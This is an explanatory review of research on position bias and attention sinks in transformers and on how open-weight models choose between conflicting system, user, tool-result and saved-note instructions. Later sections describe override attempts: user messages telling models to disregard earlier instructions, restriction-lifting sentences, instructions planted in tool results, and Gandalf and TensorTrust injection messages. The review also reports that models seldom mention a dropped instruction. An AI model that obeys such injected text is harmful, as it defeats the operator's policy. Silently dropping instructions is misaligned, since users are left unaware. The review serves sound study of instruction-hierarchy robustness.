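Suppose there are three tokens, and each spreads its attention evenly over itself and the tokens before it. After one layer, the third token is an equal mix of all three. In the second layer it mixes them again, but by now half of the second token comes from the first. The first token's share of the third is therefore

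$$\frac{1}{3}\left(1 + \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{3}\right) = \frac{11}{18} \approx 61\%$$

while the second token supplies 28% and the third only 11%. After another layer, the first token's share is 79%.

*On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that in a network made only of attention layers, the first token's share of influence approaches 100% as the network gets deeper, whatever the text is. *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* (2026) notes that large transformers don't collapse onto the first token like this. One reason is their residual connections, which add each layer's result to a token's existing vector instead of replacing it. If half of each new vector comes from attention and half carries over, then after two layers the third token draws 32% from the first token, 24% from the second and 44% from itself, so the middle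 token now has the least influence.

Chowdhury (2026), in *Lost in the Middle at Birth*, found the same U shape in an untrained 24-layer Qwen2 network with random weights. Chowdhury measured how strongly each of 2,048 input tokens affected the network's output at the last token. Removing the position encoding, which represents how far apart two tokens are, made almost no difference. The strongest positions had about 100 times the influence of the weakest before training and about 1,000 times after it, so ordinary pretraining did not flatten the curve.

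The architecture alone therefore favours the beginning of the input and, at the other end, only the very last token. In a chat prompt, that token is normally part of the marker that opens the reply, not part of the user's request. In the pretrained network, training had widened the advantage at the end to roughly the last 10% to 15% of tokens, enough to include a short user message.

Chowdhury also joined 300-token excerpts from different documents without separators. The pretrained network was unusually sensitive to tokens at the joins and the untrained one was not, so networks learn to detect document boundaries from data. Chowdhury measured influence and does not claim to show how accurately a model retrieves text. The advantage of early text may also matter little in short prompts. *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling* (2026) reports that in three older models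 the preference for recent words grew in deeper layers, while the preference for the first words stayed weak.

### The attention sink

Trained models have another bias towards the start of the text. Many of their attention heads give most of their attention to the first token, even when it means nothing. Researchers call such a token an attention sink.

Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, measure it with a sink rate. For a network with $K$ heads across all its layers and an input of $T$ tokens, the sink rate of the first token is

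$$\text{sink rate} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{h=1}^{K} \mathbf{1}\!\left[\frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T}\alpha^{(h)}_{i1} > \varepsilon\right]$$

where $\alpha^{(h)}_{i1}$ is the weight that token $i$ gives to the first token in head $h$, and the bracket counts as 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The usual threshold $\varepsilon$ is 0.3. A head counts if the first token receives more than 30% of the attention on average, and the sink rate is the share of heads that count.

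With even attention over 64 tokens, the first token would receive an average weight of only 0.07, and the sink rate would be zero. In a small model that Gu and colleagues trained, the sink appeared between 1,000 and 2,000 training steps. So unlike the U shape, which exists before training, the sink develops during training.

Models seem to learn attention sinks because attention weights must sum to one. A head with nothing useful to add must still attend to something, and the first token works well for this because the vector it passes on is very small. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues) describes a head in Google's Gemma 7B that attends sharply to the previous token when that token is an apostrophe and to the start token otherwise, so most of the time it changes almost nothing.

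"Why do LLMs attend to the first token?" argues that attention sinks keep a deep network from blending its tokens until they are hard to tell apart. The effect of changing "greatest" to "best" in a prompt spread much further through Gemma without the start token. Larger models, which have more layers, also have stronger sinks. At a stricter threshold of 0.8, the sink rate is 46% for Llama 3.1 8B and 78% for the 405B version.

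Gu and colleagues trained a one-billion-parameter model without the rule that attention weights must sum to one. Its sink rate was 2.46%, compared with 45.11% for an ordinary model, and its loss was almost the same (3.10 against 3.07). But this rule may not be the only cause. *First-Token Attraction in Mamba Dynamics* (2026) reports a similar pull towards the first token in Mamba, a network that processes text in order without ordinary attention.

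The network can also detect the first token regardless of what the text says. The first token can attend only to itself, so its attention output contains only its own information, while every later token's output is a weighted average over itself and the tokens before it. In *What Makes Position Zero Special?*, Peng, Li and colleagues (2026) traced how Llama 3.1 8B uses this difference to turn any first token, within two layers, into a large vector that points in nearly the same direction for every input.

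### Changing what comes first

Even if the architecture makes the first position easy to find, the layout of the training data could still determine what the model learns to rely on there. Barbero and colleagues tested this with 120-million-parameter models, each trained on 30 billion tokens in sequences of 2,048. They varied the document mask and the use of a start token, then tested most of the models with and without that token in front of the text.

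| Training layout | Input at test | Sink rate | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| No mask, no start token | text alone | 65.15% | 2.70 |
| No mask, start token always first | start token, then text | 90.84% | 2.69 |
| No mask, start token always first | text alone | 0.05% | 7.56 |
| Document mask, no start token | text alone | 28.23% | 2.67 |
| Document mask, start token on every document | start token, then text | 83.33% | 2.67 |
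| Document mask, start token on every document | text alone | 50.24% | 2.68 |
| Document mask, start token always first | start token, then text | 90.56% | 2.67 |
| Document mask, start token always first | text alone | 0.00% | 7.78 |

In layouts where the start token always came first in the sequence, every later token could attend to it, even across the document mask, and the models came to depend on it. Without it, the sink vanished and the loss rose to 7.56, which is about as uncertain as choosing among 1,900 equally likely tokens, up from about 15. When training had no fixed start token, the sink formed on whichever token came first.

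The sink was much weaker with the document mask alone (28% against 65%), possibly because a mask shortens the context that most tokens can use. In separate runs, the same researchers found almost no sink in models trained on 128-token sequences and much stronger sinks with longer sequences. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) also name the mix of context lengths in training as one of two main causes of sinks in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*. Layout therefore affects how strong the sink is and which token the model relies on to form it, but every model still had a sink when its input followed its training format.

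Results for larger models are similar, except for Mistral 7B. When Peng and colleagues removed the start token from Llama 3.1 8B, the sink rate fell only from 93.69% to 89.40%, and it hardly changed from the third layer onwards. In Mistral 7B it fell from 87.45% to 1.87%, yet the loss improved slightly, from 2.44 to 2.39. Evidently, a model that relies on a start token for its sink can still work well without either. Peng and colleagues attribute the difference between the two models to Mistral's sliding-window attention, in which the start token falls outside the window as the text gets longer.

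They also trained models of about a billion parameters from scratch. After 20 billion tokens, the sink rate was 36.33% with a start token in the training data and 10.34% without one. After 100 billion, the rates were 76.58% with it and 79.89% without it, and scores on standard benchmarks were nearly the same. The start token made the sink form sooner but had little effect by the end of training. They propose that when the first position always holds the same token, its prediction is easier to learn, so it can become a sink sooner.

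Gu and colleagues moved the sink by changing a few tokens in each training sequence. Their small baseline model had a sink rate of 18.18%. Replacing the first token of every sequence with a random one left the sink in place, with a rate of 27.03%. When they randomised the first two tokens, the sink moved to the second, with a rate of 14.08% there and 1.98% on the first. Putting the same token in second or third place in every sequence also moved the sink to that token.

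Concatenate-and-cut can start a sequence in the middle of a recipe, so the first word is more or less arbitrary. Judging by the result with a random first token, this doesn't prevent a sink from forming. Data can move the sink a few places, but apparently not into the middle of a prompt. *Attention Needs to Focus* (2026) describes pretraining with a fixed token at different positions. The token became the sink when it was near the beginning, but when it was about 16 or more tokens in, the sink returned to the first token.

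Designers can try to build an attention sink into the architecture. OpenAI's gpt-oss models have a learned sink separate from the text. *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (2026) reports that in a test of a similar design, the learned sink absorbed much of the attention in some heads, but the first token remained the main sink in others.

### What the data asks a model to retrieve

Sinks concern where attention goes. In *Lost in the Middle*, Salvatore, Wang and Zhang tested how well models retrieve items from different positions. They trained two sizes of GPT-2 and a one-billion-parameter Llama model from scratch on lists of 64 random nouns, using two tasks from research on human memory. In free recall, the model must repeat the whole list in any order, and in running span, it must repeat only the last one to seven items.

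Models trained on running span favoured recent items, as the task required. Models trained on free recall tended to begin with the first item, even though that task gives every item equal importance. When trained on both tasks together, the GPT-2 models recalled the two ends better than the middle, while the Llama model recalled nearly everything but started from either end. Another task, in which models filled gaps in lists of symbols, produced similar curves.

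The preference for recent items therefore depended on the data, but the preference for early items appeared even though nothing in the data encouraged it. To see whether the architecture was responsible, the team trained two other kinds of network on free recall. A recurrent network, which processes a list one item at a time, also favoured early items. T5, which can attend in both directions, did not. T5 differs from the other models in more than its attention, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the causal mask.

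Experiments by Wu and colleagues come closer to isolating the architecture's effect. They trained small attention-only networks on lists of eight labelled items, followed by a query that matched one of them. When the match was equally likely to be anywhere in the list, the networks still favoured early positions, and networks with more layers did so more strongly. When the match was always either first or last, networks with a position encoding learned to favour both ends, while a network with a causal mask but no position encoding learned to favour only the start. The causal mask creates the bias towards early items, and the data can add a bias towards recent items if the network has a way to represent position.

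Real text has similar effects. *Probability Consistency in Large Language Models* (2025) compares models trained on scientific text in its normal order, in reverse and with its tokens shuffled. The models trained on normal and reversed text attended unusually strongly to the nearest and the most distant tokens. In the model trained on shuffled text, attention generally declined with distance. Strong attention to the most distant tokens therefore depends partly on training on coherent text.

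### How often training covers each distance

Data also determines how much practice a model gets at each distance. An, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Why Does the Effective Context Length of LLMs Fall Short?*, counted how often two tokens in the same training sequence are $d$ positions apart:

$$f(d) = \sum_{s} \max(n_s - d,\, 0)$$

Here $n_s$ is the number of tokens in sequence $s$. An eight-token sequence has seven pairs of adjacent tokens but only one pair seven positions apart, so short distances would be more common even if every document were long.

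In one analysis of SlimPajama, a large pretraining dataset, more than 80% of token pairs in a 2,048-token window were at most 1,024 positions apart, and fewer than 5% were 1,536 or more apart. The analysis kept short documents separate. If packing filled every sequence and there were no document mask, 25% of pairs would be 1,024 or more apart and 6% would be 1,536 or more apart. Packing therefore adds some training on distant pairs, although many of the extra pairs join unrelated documents.

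To test whether this practice matters, An and colleagues trained two models with 1.3 billion parameters, one on 2,048-token sequences and one on sequences twice as long. They hid four six-digit numbers in a text and recorded the greatest length at which each model could still find at least two. The model trained on longer sequences reached 1,400 tokens after 400 billion tokens of training, while the other needed about a trillion. But both reached 1,280 tokens when training had covered that distance about 100 billion times. Retrieval at a given distance seems to depend on how often training has covered that distance, and sequence length matters mainly because it changes that number.

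The researchers then adjusted trained models so that distant tokens appeared to be at shorter distances, which were more common in training. Without further training, this raised scores on the same kind of test by an average of 18 points across seven open models. The models could evidently use the distant text once it appeared to be at a familiar distance, so at least part of the failure came from too little training at long distances.

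This is the best evidence that pretraining data can put early text at a disadvantage, but it has two limits as an explanation for ignored system messages. First, Llama 3.1 has a window of about 128,000 tokens, and its retrieval got much worse only beyond about 90,000. Most conversations are far shorter. Second, the frequency of long-distance pairs can't be all that matters. A document mask removes many of these pairs, yet Zhao and colleagues found that models trained with one tended to make better use of passages near the beginning of a prompt. Training on distant text probably helps most when that text is relevant to the word the model has to predict.

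### Why a sink is not obedience

The attention sink is weak evidence that models give the system message special weight because it comes first, mainly because a sink carries little information. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), a survey, defines a sink as a token that receives a large share of attention but contributes little.

The causal mask strengthens this objection. The first token can't attend to anything after it, so its vector can't depend on the instruction that follows. In a chat prompt, the first token is usually a start token or the marker that opens the system message. Its vector is the same whether the company asks for JSON or for French. A head that gives 80% of its attention to that token has only 20% left for everything else, including the company's request.

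Gu and colleagues showed that an attention sink needs no content. They gave each head an extra position to attend to, with a value vector of zeros. The sink moved there, and the sink rate on the first token fell to 0.00%. The loss was 3.72, compared with 3.73 without the extra position.

Sinks can still be useful. When Salvatore and colleagues disrupted the layers with strong sinks, free recall got worse throughout the list, especially at the start, while running span did not change significantly. Disrupting attention at other positions did only local damage. These results link sinks to the retrieval of early text, but they are better explained by sinks helping the network keep its tokens distinct than by sinks storing the content of that text. The method also disrupted whole layers, so it may have removed more than the sinks.

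*On the Nature of Attention Sink that Shapes Decoding Strategy in Omni-LLMs* (2026) challenges the view that sinks are empty. In models that process audio and video, removing the dominant part of the vector that attracts attention to the sinks hurt performance, and adding information to the sinks improved it. So a sink can have a function and can be made to carry content. But a useful signal that every token shares is different from a particular instruction, and these experiments did not involve conflicting requests.

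Chat training gives another reason to think that sinks don't determine which instruction a model follows. Gu and colleagues found a sink rate of 99.02% in the pretrained version of Llama 3 8B and 98.85% in the chat version. Training on the instruction hierarchy can greatly change which instruction a model follows, so if sinks determined this, instruction tuning would probably change them more. The successor model, Llama 3.1 8B, also has a strong sink, but its chat version rarely obeyed the system message in the short *Control Illusion* conflicts, even though that message came first.

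The architecture could still affect precedence indirectly. A network can easily identify the first position, so fine-tuning could teach a model to privilege the earliest text. Causal attention would make that rule easy to learn, but the training examples would still have to reward it. Testing whether a model follows such a rule requires presenting the same two conflicting instructions in both orders and measuring how often each wins. Sink rates and retrieval scores cannot show this.

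## Position, role or label: what decides when they are separated?

The trial in which Qwen3-8B followed a tool result over four other instructions comes from a study of position, role and label that Laddha and colleagues reported in October 2026. The study covered 1,887,356 replies from 14 open-weight models.

Each of their 1,080 scenarios has a task and up to five instructions that no reply can satisfy together. In one, the task is to report how much of a billing library its tests cover, and each instruction names a different tool for measuring it. The tools all do the same job, so the model has no practical reason to prefer one. Other scenarios concern where to save a file, how to format an answer, what order to run three steps in, or whether to carry out an action. Agents running on Claude Opus 5 wrote the scenarios one at a time, and the researchers reviewed every batch. Short programs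 score the replies, so no other language model has to judge which instruction the model followed.

The instructions come from five sources. An operator policy and a repository configuration share the system message, or the developer message on gpt-oss. In most of the experiments, the user, a tool result and a saved note each have their own message. The note has the user role but is labeled as a note from an earlier session.

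The models are Alibaba's Qwen 3 and Qwen 3.5, with 0.6 billion to 122 billion parameters, and OpenAI's two gpt-oss models. Each Qwen model ran with and without written reasoning, which makes 26 configurations. The team finalized its Qwen 3 findings in writing before computing any results for the other two families. It looked for further patterns in half the scenarios and tested them on the other half. Percentages are shares of decided replies unless stated otherwise.

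### One message or two

The simplest experiment sets the user's instruction against the saved note. One layout puts both in the same message as the task. The other puts each in its own message, followed by the task in a third. All the messages have the user role, and each layout is tested with the instruction first and with the note first.

| Family | Earlier instruction wins, one message | Earlier instruction wins, separate messages |
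|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 72–90% | 25–48% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 80–95% | 23–63% |
| gpt-oss | 75–76% | 53% |

When both instructions were in one message, the earlier one won most decided replies in all 26 configurations. When the same words were split, in the same order, into separate messages, its share fell by 20 to 61 points. For Qwen3-8B without reasoning, it fell from 87% to 34%, so the later instruction usually won.

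Merging the messages also puts both instructions next to the task, which could have caused the difference. The system message provides a check because it contains the operator policy and the repository configuration but not the task. There too, the later of the two instructions won only 11% to 36% of the time, so the earlier instruction's advantage seems to come from sharing a message with the later one.

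Neither distance nor the causal mask easily explains the change. Splitting the message adds only a few marker tokens between the instructions, too few to make a pretraining cut between them noticeably more likely. The mask lets the later instruction attend to the earlier one in both layouts. A bias towards early text might help explain why the model follows the earlier instruction when both are in one message, but something about the boundary between messages must weaken or reverse that bias.

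Older evidence on compatible instructions shows a similar contrast. *Order Matters* (Zeng, He and colleagues, 2025) varied the order of seven compatible requirements in a task given to models from 2024 and earlier. The user either gave all the requirements in one message or added them one at a time, with the model replying after each and only the final reply scored. Llama 3 8B met more of the requirements when the hardest came first. The gap between the best and worst orders was about 8 points with one message and 26 points with several.

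The requirements were also scored separately by kind. Those about content, such as adding a postscript, were among the easiest, so they came near the start when the order ran from easiest to hardest and near the end when it was reversed. In a single message, Llama 3 8B met them 81% of the time near the start and 75% near the end. Over several messages, it met them 17% of the time near the start and 87% near the end. Some requirements did not follow this pattern, and the model may have dropped the postscript while revising its answer. Still, Laddha and colleagues found the same contrast, with early text doing slightly better within a message and much worse across several.

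### A policy at the top of the prompt

The system message is normally separate from the instructions that conflict with it, so the advantage of coming first inside a message doesn't protect it. In the main experiment, a policy or configuration in the system message conflicted with a later instruction from the user, a tool result or a saved note. Qwen 3 followed the system message 6% to 17% of the time, Qwen 3.5 followed it 12% to 42% of the time, and the two gpt-oss models followed it 63% and 76% of the time.

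Position explains part of this. When user, tool and note instructions conflicted and were tested in both orders, Qwen 3 models followed the later one 69% to 89% of the time, Qwen 3.5 models 60% to 81%, and gpt-oss models 51% to 58%. Without reasoning, Qwen3-8B followed an early instruction from one of these sources in 16% of conflicts, but an early instruction in the system message in only 7%. On gpt-oss-120b, the corresponding figures were 49% and 76%. Placing an instruction in the system or developer message seems to make gpt-oss more likely to follow it and Qwen3-8B slightly less likely.

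One would expect this from gpt-oss's training in ranking roles, but comparing the families doesn't isolate that training. The gpt-oss models also have a different chat format, and there are only two of them. Qwen 3 ran on older software at a different numerical precision. Comparing gpt-oss-120b with Qwen3.5-122B is cleaner because they are about the same size and ran on similar software. The Qwen model followed the policy in 35% of decided replies without reasoning and 37% with it, compared with 76% for gpt-oss-120b.

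The two gpt-oss models also often asked for more information instead of acting, and those replies don't count as decided. Of all usable replies, including the undecided ones, gpt-oss-120b followed the policy in 51% and Qwen3.5-122B in about 30%. For gpt-oss-20b the share was only 35%, the same as for Qwen3.5-27B without reasoning. A company that wants its policy carried out may care more about this share of all usable replies, although asking a question is often better than following the wrong instruction.

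Longer prompts weakened the gpt-oss result further. For 50 of the scenarios, the researchers placed each instruction inside realistic text, such as an operator prompt of about 200 words. The policy's win rate on these scenarios fell from 76% to 46% on gpt-oss-20b and from 85% to 70% on gpt-oss-120b. On Qwen, it rose in some cases and fell in others. Results from one-line instructions are therefore a poor guide to exact win rates in a deployed product.

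### The system role against the same words from a user

To test the effect of the role alone, Laddha and colleagues put the same policy, word for word, in either the real system message or a user message. Both versions kept the label, such as "Operator policy for this deployment". The policy always had its own message, and the task came last. The table covers the cases where the policy came first. It gives the policy's win rate in the system role minus its win rate in the user role, in percentage points. A negative number means the model was less likely to obey the policy when it was in the system role.

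| Family | Tool calls and file writes | Step order and refusal | Format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | −49 to −6 | −29 to 0 | −4 to +3 |
| Qwen 3.5 | −30 to −9 | −27 to 0 | −4 to +13 |
| gpt-oss | −14 and −11 | +19 and +26 | +11 and +14 |

For tool calls and file writes, the system role reduced obedience in all 26 configurations. This is strange for gpt-oss, which OpenAI trained to follow the developer message over the user's.

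The researchers point out that the policy's position relative to the tool definitions, rather than its role, could cause the penalty. When a model can use tools, each of these chat formats puts the tool definitions in the system or developer turn. A policy in the system role therefore sits beside a block of technical definitions, while the same policy in a user message comes after them. The experiment can't separate the effect of the role from the effect of this placement. The penalty disappears on format tasks, which need no tools.

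The placement of the tool definitions is unlikely to be the whole explanation, though. Tasks about step order and refusal also use tools, so their definitions go in the same place. Qwen usually shows a penalty on these tasks, but gpt-oss gains 19 and 26 points. Either the placement matters only for some decisions, or gpt-oss's role training outweighs it when the model decides whether to act and in what order. Moving the definitions while leaving the policy in place would help distinguish these two explanations.

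Moving the policy to the end gives clearer evidence that gpt-oss responds to the role. When the policy came last, it won about 88% of the time as a developer message on both gpt-oss models, compared with 54% and 63% as the same labelled text in a user message. Moving the policy from first to last also helped on Qwen 3, by 20 to 48 points, but a user message in the last position usually did as well or better. Qwen 3 seems to respond mainly to the late position, whereas gpt-oss responds to the role as well. The Qwen 3.5 template does not allow this test. Given these results, a company could repeat its policy late in the prompt, but an instruction planted in a late tool result would also benefit from its position.

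The study gives less direct evidence about labels, because both versions of the policy carry the same one. Comparing the labelled policy in a user message with other early instructions gives a rough estimate of the label's effect, using only conflicts where both instructions precede the task. On Qwen3-8B without reasoning, the labelled policy won 37% of the time and the other early instructions 31%, a difference within the margin of error. On gpt-oss-120b, the figures were 68% and 52%. The words "operator policy" may therefore make gpt-oss somewhat more likely to follow an instruction, even in a user message. But the two figures for each model come from different experiments, and some of the other instructions had their own labels, so only a test that removes the label would measure its effect properly.

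### Where the task sits, and what happens with more than two instructions

On Qwen 3, the later instruction's advantage depends strongly on where the task appears. Without reasoning, Qwen3-8B followed the later instruction 91% of the time when it came after the task, and 69% when both instructions came before the task. Across the Qwen 3 models, this gap was 17 to 29 points. Laddha and colleagues suggest that a model may read an instruction that follows the task as a correction, since people often make a request in a chat and then change their minds about a detail.

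The team also asked whether results from pairs of instructions predict what happens when three or five conflict. They need not. Suppose A beats B half the time, and A and B each beat C 70% of the time. A model's order of preference could vary from reply to reply in either of these ways:

| Order of preference | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 50% | 20% |
| B, A, C | 20% | 50% |
| C, B, A | 30% | 0% |
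| C, A, B | 0% | 30% |

Both models give the same results on every pair, so testing pairs cannot distinguish them. With all three instructions present, however, A wins half the time in model 1 and B wins half the time in model 2.

Pairs do settle the matter under an additional assumption, Luce's choice axiom. It gives each option $i$ a fixed strength $v_i$, so that the chance of choosing it from any set $S$ is

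$$P(i \mid S) = \frac{v_i}{\sum_{j \in S} v_j}$$

The researchers fitted several models of this kind to the pairs and used them to forecast the larger conflicts. Adding the position of the task to a forecast based on the order of the instructions improved it in all 26 configurations. Adding a separate strength for each source, such as the user or the operator, improved the order-based forecast for both gpt-oss models and for 10 of 14 Qwen 3.5 configurations, but for only 3 of 10 on Qwen 3. So on Qwen 3, knowing who sent an instruction usually adds little once its place in the order is known. The best possible forecast from the sources and their order would still correctly predict the winner in only 44% to 70% of replies, because much depends on the scenario.

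Reasoning changes how models treat a stated ranking much more consistently than it changes how they treat roles. In another experiment, two instructions each had a priority number, and the system message included the rule that the lower number wins. Reasoning raised the share of decided replies in which Qwen3.5-35B-A3B followed this rule from 68% to 94%. In the test of roles, however, reasoning made the same model 13 points less likely to obey a policy at the start of the system message. The sampling settings also differed between the two modes, so reasoning may not account for all of either change. Still, the model evidently could apply a ranking stated in the prompt, but it did not use that ability to put the system message first.

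Users would rarely learn that a model had dropped an instruction. A keyword search found that at most 2.9% of decided replies in any configuration mentioned the conflict or hedged.

### The System Authority Delta

Two months earlier, Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Choose Sides*, had proposed a single number for how much the system role adds. Their benchmark has 41 pairs of incompatible requirements, such as JSON or plain English, bullets or numbered lists, and past or present tense. They ran each pair in both directions on 50 tasks and eight models, under four conditions:

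- **A:** one requirement in the system message and only the task in the user's.
- **B:** one requirement in the user's message and no system message.
- **C:** one requirement in the system message and the opposite one in the user's.
- **D:** both requirements in a single user message.

Conditions A and B check that the models can do what they are told. All eight met a requirement at least 94% of the time when nothing opposed it. In condition C, they followed the system's requirement in anything from 10% of replies (Llama 3.1 8B) to 96%. The System Authority Delta compares conditions C and D:

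$$\text{SAD} = \text{SCR}_C^{\text{bare}} - D_{\text{first}}$$

Here $\text{SCR}_C^{\text{bare}}$ is the share of replies in condition C that follow only the system's requirement when no added phrases stress or challenge that requirement. $D_{\text{first}}$ is the rate at which the model follows the first requirement when both requirements are in one user message. A positive score should mean that the system role adds authority, and a negative score that it reduces authority.

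| Model | System Authority Delta | Group in the study |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | +0.45 | hierarchy |
| gpt-oss-20b | +0.20 | hierarchy |
| Gemma-4-E4B | +0.19 | hierarchy |
| Gemma-3-27B | +0.02 | no effect |
| Gemma-4-E2B | −0.03 | no effect |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.15 | anti-hierarchy |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −0.26 | anti-hierarchy |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.29 | anti-hierarchy |

The trouble is that conditions C and D differ in two ways. Condition C gives one requirement the system role, but it also puts the two requirements in separate messages. Let $S$ be the rate at which the model follows the earlier requirement when both are in separate user messages. The score then splits into two parts:

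$$\text{SAD} = \underbrace{(\text{SCR}_C^{\text{bare}} - S)}_{\text{effect of the role}} + \underbrace{(S - D_{\text{first}})}_{\text{effect of the boundary}}$$

Balp-Straffon and colleagues did not measure $S$, but their comparison of one message with two suggests how large the boundary's effect is. The difference was negative in all 26 configurations, from −0.20 to −0.61. For Qwen3-8B without reasoning, it was −0.53, even though every instruction was in a user message. A model that ignored roles entirely could therefore get a strongly negative score. The boundary alone could produce scores as negative as the three "anti-hierarchy" scores, which range from −0.15 to −0.29.

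The format tasks in the test of roles support the same conclusion. Most of the 41 conflicts concern format, language or style, and on format tasks the system role made almost no difference to Qwen 3's behavior when the number of messages stayed the same. If Qwen2.5-7B behaves like its successors, its negative score probably comes more from the message boundary than from a tendency to give the system role less weight.

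Gemma-3-27B is an accidental check on the measure. Its chat template has no system role and joins the system text to the user's message, so conditions C and D give it nearly the same prompt, and its score should be close to zero. Balp-Straffon and colleagues plausibly attribute its score of +0.02 to the missing role, but the boundary between the requirements is also missing, so we can't tell from this model which of the two matters.

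This criticism has limits. Laddha and colleagues tested 14 models, but none from the Llama or Gemma families, which the boundary may affect differently. Because no rate can exceed 100%, Gemma-4-31B's score of +0.45 means that it followed the first requirement at most 55% of the time in condition D. It is therefore unlikely to have a strong preference for whatever comes first in a message.

gpt-oss-20b is in both studies, and its results don't add up neatly. The boundary lowered the earlier instruction's win rate by 20 points, and the developer role raised the policy's by 11 points on format tasks. Together they suggest a score of about −0.09, but the measured score was +0.20. The tasks, labels and ways of counting replies differ, so the numbers from one study can't correct the scores in the other. The positive scores are also safer than the negative ones. If a boundary weakens the earlier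 requirement in those models too, the system role must add more than the score indicates.

Balp-Straffon and colleagues also tried different wordings in condition C. More authoritative wording in the system message raised gpt-oss-20b's obedience by 27 points but had almost no effect on Llama 3.1 8B. When user messages told the model to disregard its earlier instructions, the two Llama models' obedience fell to nearly zero, while that of the three models in the hierarchy group did not drop comparably. This difference doesn't depend on condition D, so it supports the division into groups even if the scores are biased.

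The team trained linear probes on Llama 3.1 8B's activations to predict which requirement would win. The best probe reached 97% accuracy, with both outcomes weighted equally, compared with 80% for a classifier given only the pair of requirements, its direction and the wording styles. On four of the conflicts, steering the activations raised how often the model obeyed the system's requirement from 13% to 53%, counting only coherent replies. The activations therefore carry information about which requirement will win, and changing them can change the result. But the probe doesn't show whether the user's requirement usually wins because of its role or because it comes in a later message.

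### A boundary without a role

Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) separate boundaries from roles in another way in *The Self-Correction Illusion*. They inserted a wrong claim into a model's own reasoning and asked the model to check its work, then repeated the claim verbatim under a different role. On arithmetic problems, Llama 3.3 70B never explicitly rejected the claim when it appeared only in the model's reasoning, but did so in 87% of cases when the claim also appeared in a system message, marked as a memory.

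For Qwen2.5-72B, Chen and colleagues added the packaging in steps:

| How the claim appeared | Explicitly rejected |
|---|---|
| Only in the model's own reasoning | 16.7% |
| Repeated in square brackets | 33.3% |
| Repeated after the word "NOTE" | 36.7% |
| Repeated inside a meaningless tag | 40.0% |
| Repeated in a system message, inside a "memory" tag | 70.0% |

A boundary with no role attached accounts for up to 23 of the 53 points gained. The last step adds the other 30, but it changes both the role and the name of the tag. A nonsense tag in the system message did worse than "memory", so the word itself had some effect. Each figure comes from only 30 problems, and the gain from the last step amounts to nine of them.

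These rates measure how often the models pointed out an error, not how they chose between instructions. The models often reached the right answer without mentioning the wrong claim. Still, the result shows that marking text off from its surroundings can change how a model uses it before role has any effect. Here a boundary made the model more likely to address the marked text, whereas a boundary between two instructions made the model less likely to follow the earlier one.

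### Message markers and document markers

Among the results of experiments on conflicting instructions, the message-boundary effect is closest to what the packing account would predict. If packing has trained a model to discount text before a document's end marker, the model might partly do the same with text before the special tokens that separate messages. An earlier instruction would then have less influence when it was moved into its own message, as happened in every configuration.

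Truncation explains the boundary effect much less well than packing does. Truncation should weaken an instruction according to its distance from the reply, but these prompts are short and the distances are almost the same in both layouts. If the effect comes from data layout at all, packing is the more likely source.

Ordinary conversations could explain this at least as well. When a user sends a second message that contradicts the first, they have usually changed their mind, and a good reply follows the second message. Two contradictory lines inside one message don't suggest a change of mind. A model could learn this difference from chat training even if each sequence held only one conversation. The effect of the task's position on Qwen 3 favours this explanation. The later instruction gained most when it followed the task, where it looks most like a correction. If the model were discounting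 whatever comes before a marker, the task's position should make little difference, since markers separate the instructions in every case.

Zhao and colleagues found that their models attended across end markers, so the models had not learned to ignore the document on the other side. This also counts against the packing explanation.

The two gpt-oss models lost 20 points when the instructions moved into separate messages, while the Qwen configurations lost between 23 and 61. The smaller boundary effect on gpt-oss could come from OpenAI's training on role conflicts, its chat format or its data layout. Laddha and colleagues did not vary how the training data was packed for any of the three model families, which also differ in their training data, chat formats and role training.

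## Does role training teach roles or shortcuts?

When OpenAI trained gpt-oss to rank developer messages above user messages, the models may have learned to recognise the developer role. They may instead have learned what researchers call a shortcut, a simpler rule that gives the same answers in training. The higher-ranked message usually comes first, sets a task and reads like policy, so a model that obeyed any text with those features would do well on ordinary examples without using the role markers.

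In *The Illusion of Role Separation*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) looked for shortcuts in a version of GPT-3.5 that they had fine-tuned on data modelled on OpenAI's 2024 instruction-hierarchy work. Each system message gave a chatbot a job, such as offering general financial tips, and a set refusal for requests outside that job. The user then made a request outside it. The researchers added a sentence lifting the restriction to either the user's message or the system message. A model that goes by role should refuse in the first case and comply in the second, because only the company that set the restriction can lift it.

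The fine-tuned model refused 99.8% of the time when the sentence lifting the restriction was in the user's message and 99.2% when it was in the system message. Before fine-tuning, it refused 100% and 74% of the time, respectively. Training almost eliminated this difference, so the model had apparently learned to refuse whenever such a sentence appeared, in either message. A refusal isn't clearly wrong when the sentence is in the system message, because a system message that sets a restriction and then lifts it contradicts itself.

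### Training on harmless examples

A model can pass most tests of role training by recognising hostile text rather than roles, because hostile text appears only in the lower-ranked message during both training and testing. Wang and colleagues therefore trained only on harmless examples and tested on hostile ones.

They also simplified the task by always putting the instruction in the system message and treating the user's message as material to process, even if it looked like a request. In one example, the system message asks whether the answer to a question would be a fact, an opinion or hypothetical, and the user writes "What if humans could live forever?" The right reply is "Hypothetical". Users of ordinary chatbots give instructions too, but allowing that here would have made failures ambiguous, because the model might have confused the roles, or it might have told them apart and missed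 the conflict between their instructions.

The dataset had about 2,300 examples built on 50 system instructions. GPT-4 wrote the ambiguous user messages, and Llama-3-8B-Instruct wrote the target replies, with explicit instructions to treat the user's message as data. The team then fine-tuned the same Llama model, and later Gemma-2-9B, adjusting only the parts of the network that determine where attention goes.

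In the tests, the system message set the model up as a password checker. The hostile messages came from Gandalf and TensorTrust, two online games in which players try to get past a model's instructions. The original Llama model resisted at most 10% of the messages in any of the four test sets. After training, it resisted 90% and 86% in the two Gandalf sets and 33% in each of the two TensorTrust sets.

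### Task type and closeness to the start

The model failed some easy cases. In one, it did a grammar check that the user had asked for instead of the password check in the system message. Grammar checks resembled the tasks in its training data, which had all appeared in system messages. The team suspected that the model was deciding which text to obey based on the type of task.

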